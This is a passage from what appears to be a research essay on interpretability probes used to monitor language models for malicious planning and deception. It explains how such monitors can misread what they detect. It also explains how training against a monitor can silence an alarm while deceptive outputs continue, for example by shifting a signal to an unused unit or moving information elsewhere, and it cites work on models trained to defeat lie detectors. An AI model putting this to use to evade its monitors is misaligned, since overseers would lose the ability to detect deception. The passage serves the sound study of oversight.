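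People who use a monitor outside the conditions in which they measured its errors are therefore relying on a claim about what it detects, even if it has passed causal tests. For example, a direction in a model's states might seem to represent malicious cyber planning because it detects such planning accurately, adding it produces more planning, and removing it stops the planning. Suppose someone later finds that the direction is also active when the model does difficult but harmless work on a compiler. The earlier results would still hold, but the direction may represent long technical reasoning of any kind, which malicious planning also requires.

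For traffic like the test data, the developer can count the false alarms and adjust the threshold. In other conditions, the two readings predict different failures. If the direction represents technical reasoning, the alarm will miss simple attacks and sound for difficult but legitimate work. If it represents malicious planning, an alarm during legitimate work might mean that the model has mistaken the work for an attack. A researcher could test the second reading by correcting the model's internal state and checking whether the model stops treating the task as malicious, for example by no longer refusing it.

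Evidence of use matters most when training acts on the signal. Suppose the owner of the two-unit network wants to pass off cows at night as horses, so training rewards the output "horse" for them and penalises the network whenever the alarm sounds. Changing u to 0 would silence the alarm but lose the reward, while changing v to 1 would silence it without losing the reward, because nothing else depends on v. Training would therefore change v, and the network would go on calling the ten cows horses without setting off the alarm.

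*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to defeat the paper's method of reading hidden knowledge. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews cases in which probes got worse after training that rewarded deception, and others in which a probe failed although a linear probe could still recover the information. The failure of an old probe therefore does not show that the model has stopped distinguishing truth from falsehood.

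If a model needed an internal state to deceive people well, training could not erase that state without making the model worse at deception. This is a practical reason to prefer monitors that read states the model uses. Current probes often fail to do this. Tiwari and colleagues found that most of the features a truth probe weighted heavily had little effect on the model's answers, and *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it.

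Monitoring a state that the model uses gives only partial protection when the model is trained against the monitor. Training could move the information to other units and adapt the downstream part of the model to use it there, leaving the monitor attached to units that the model no longer uses. The developer would have to test again which states the model uses and retrain the probe on those.
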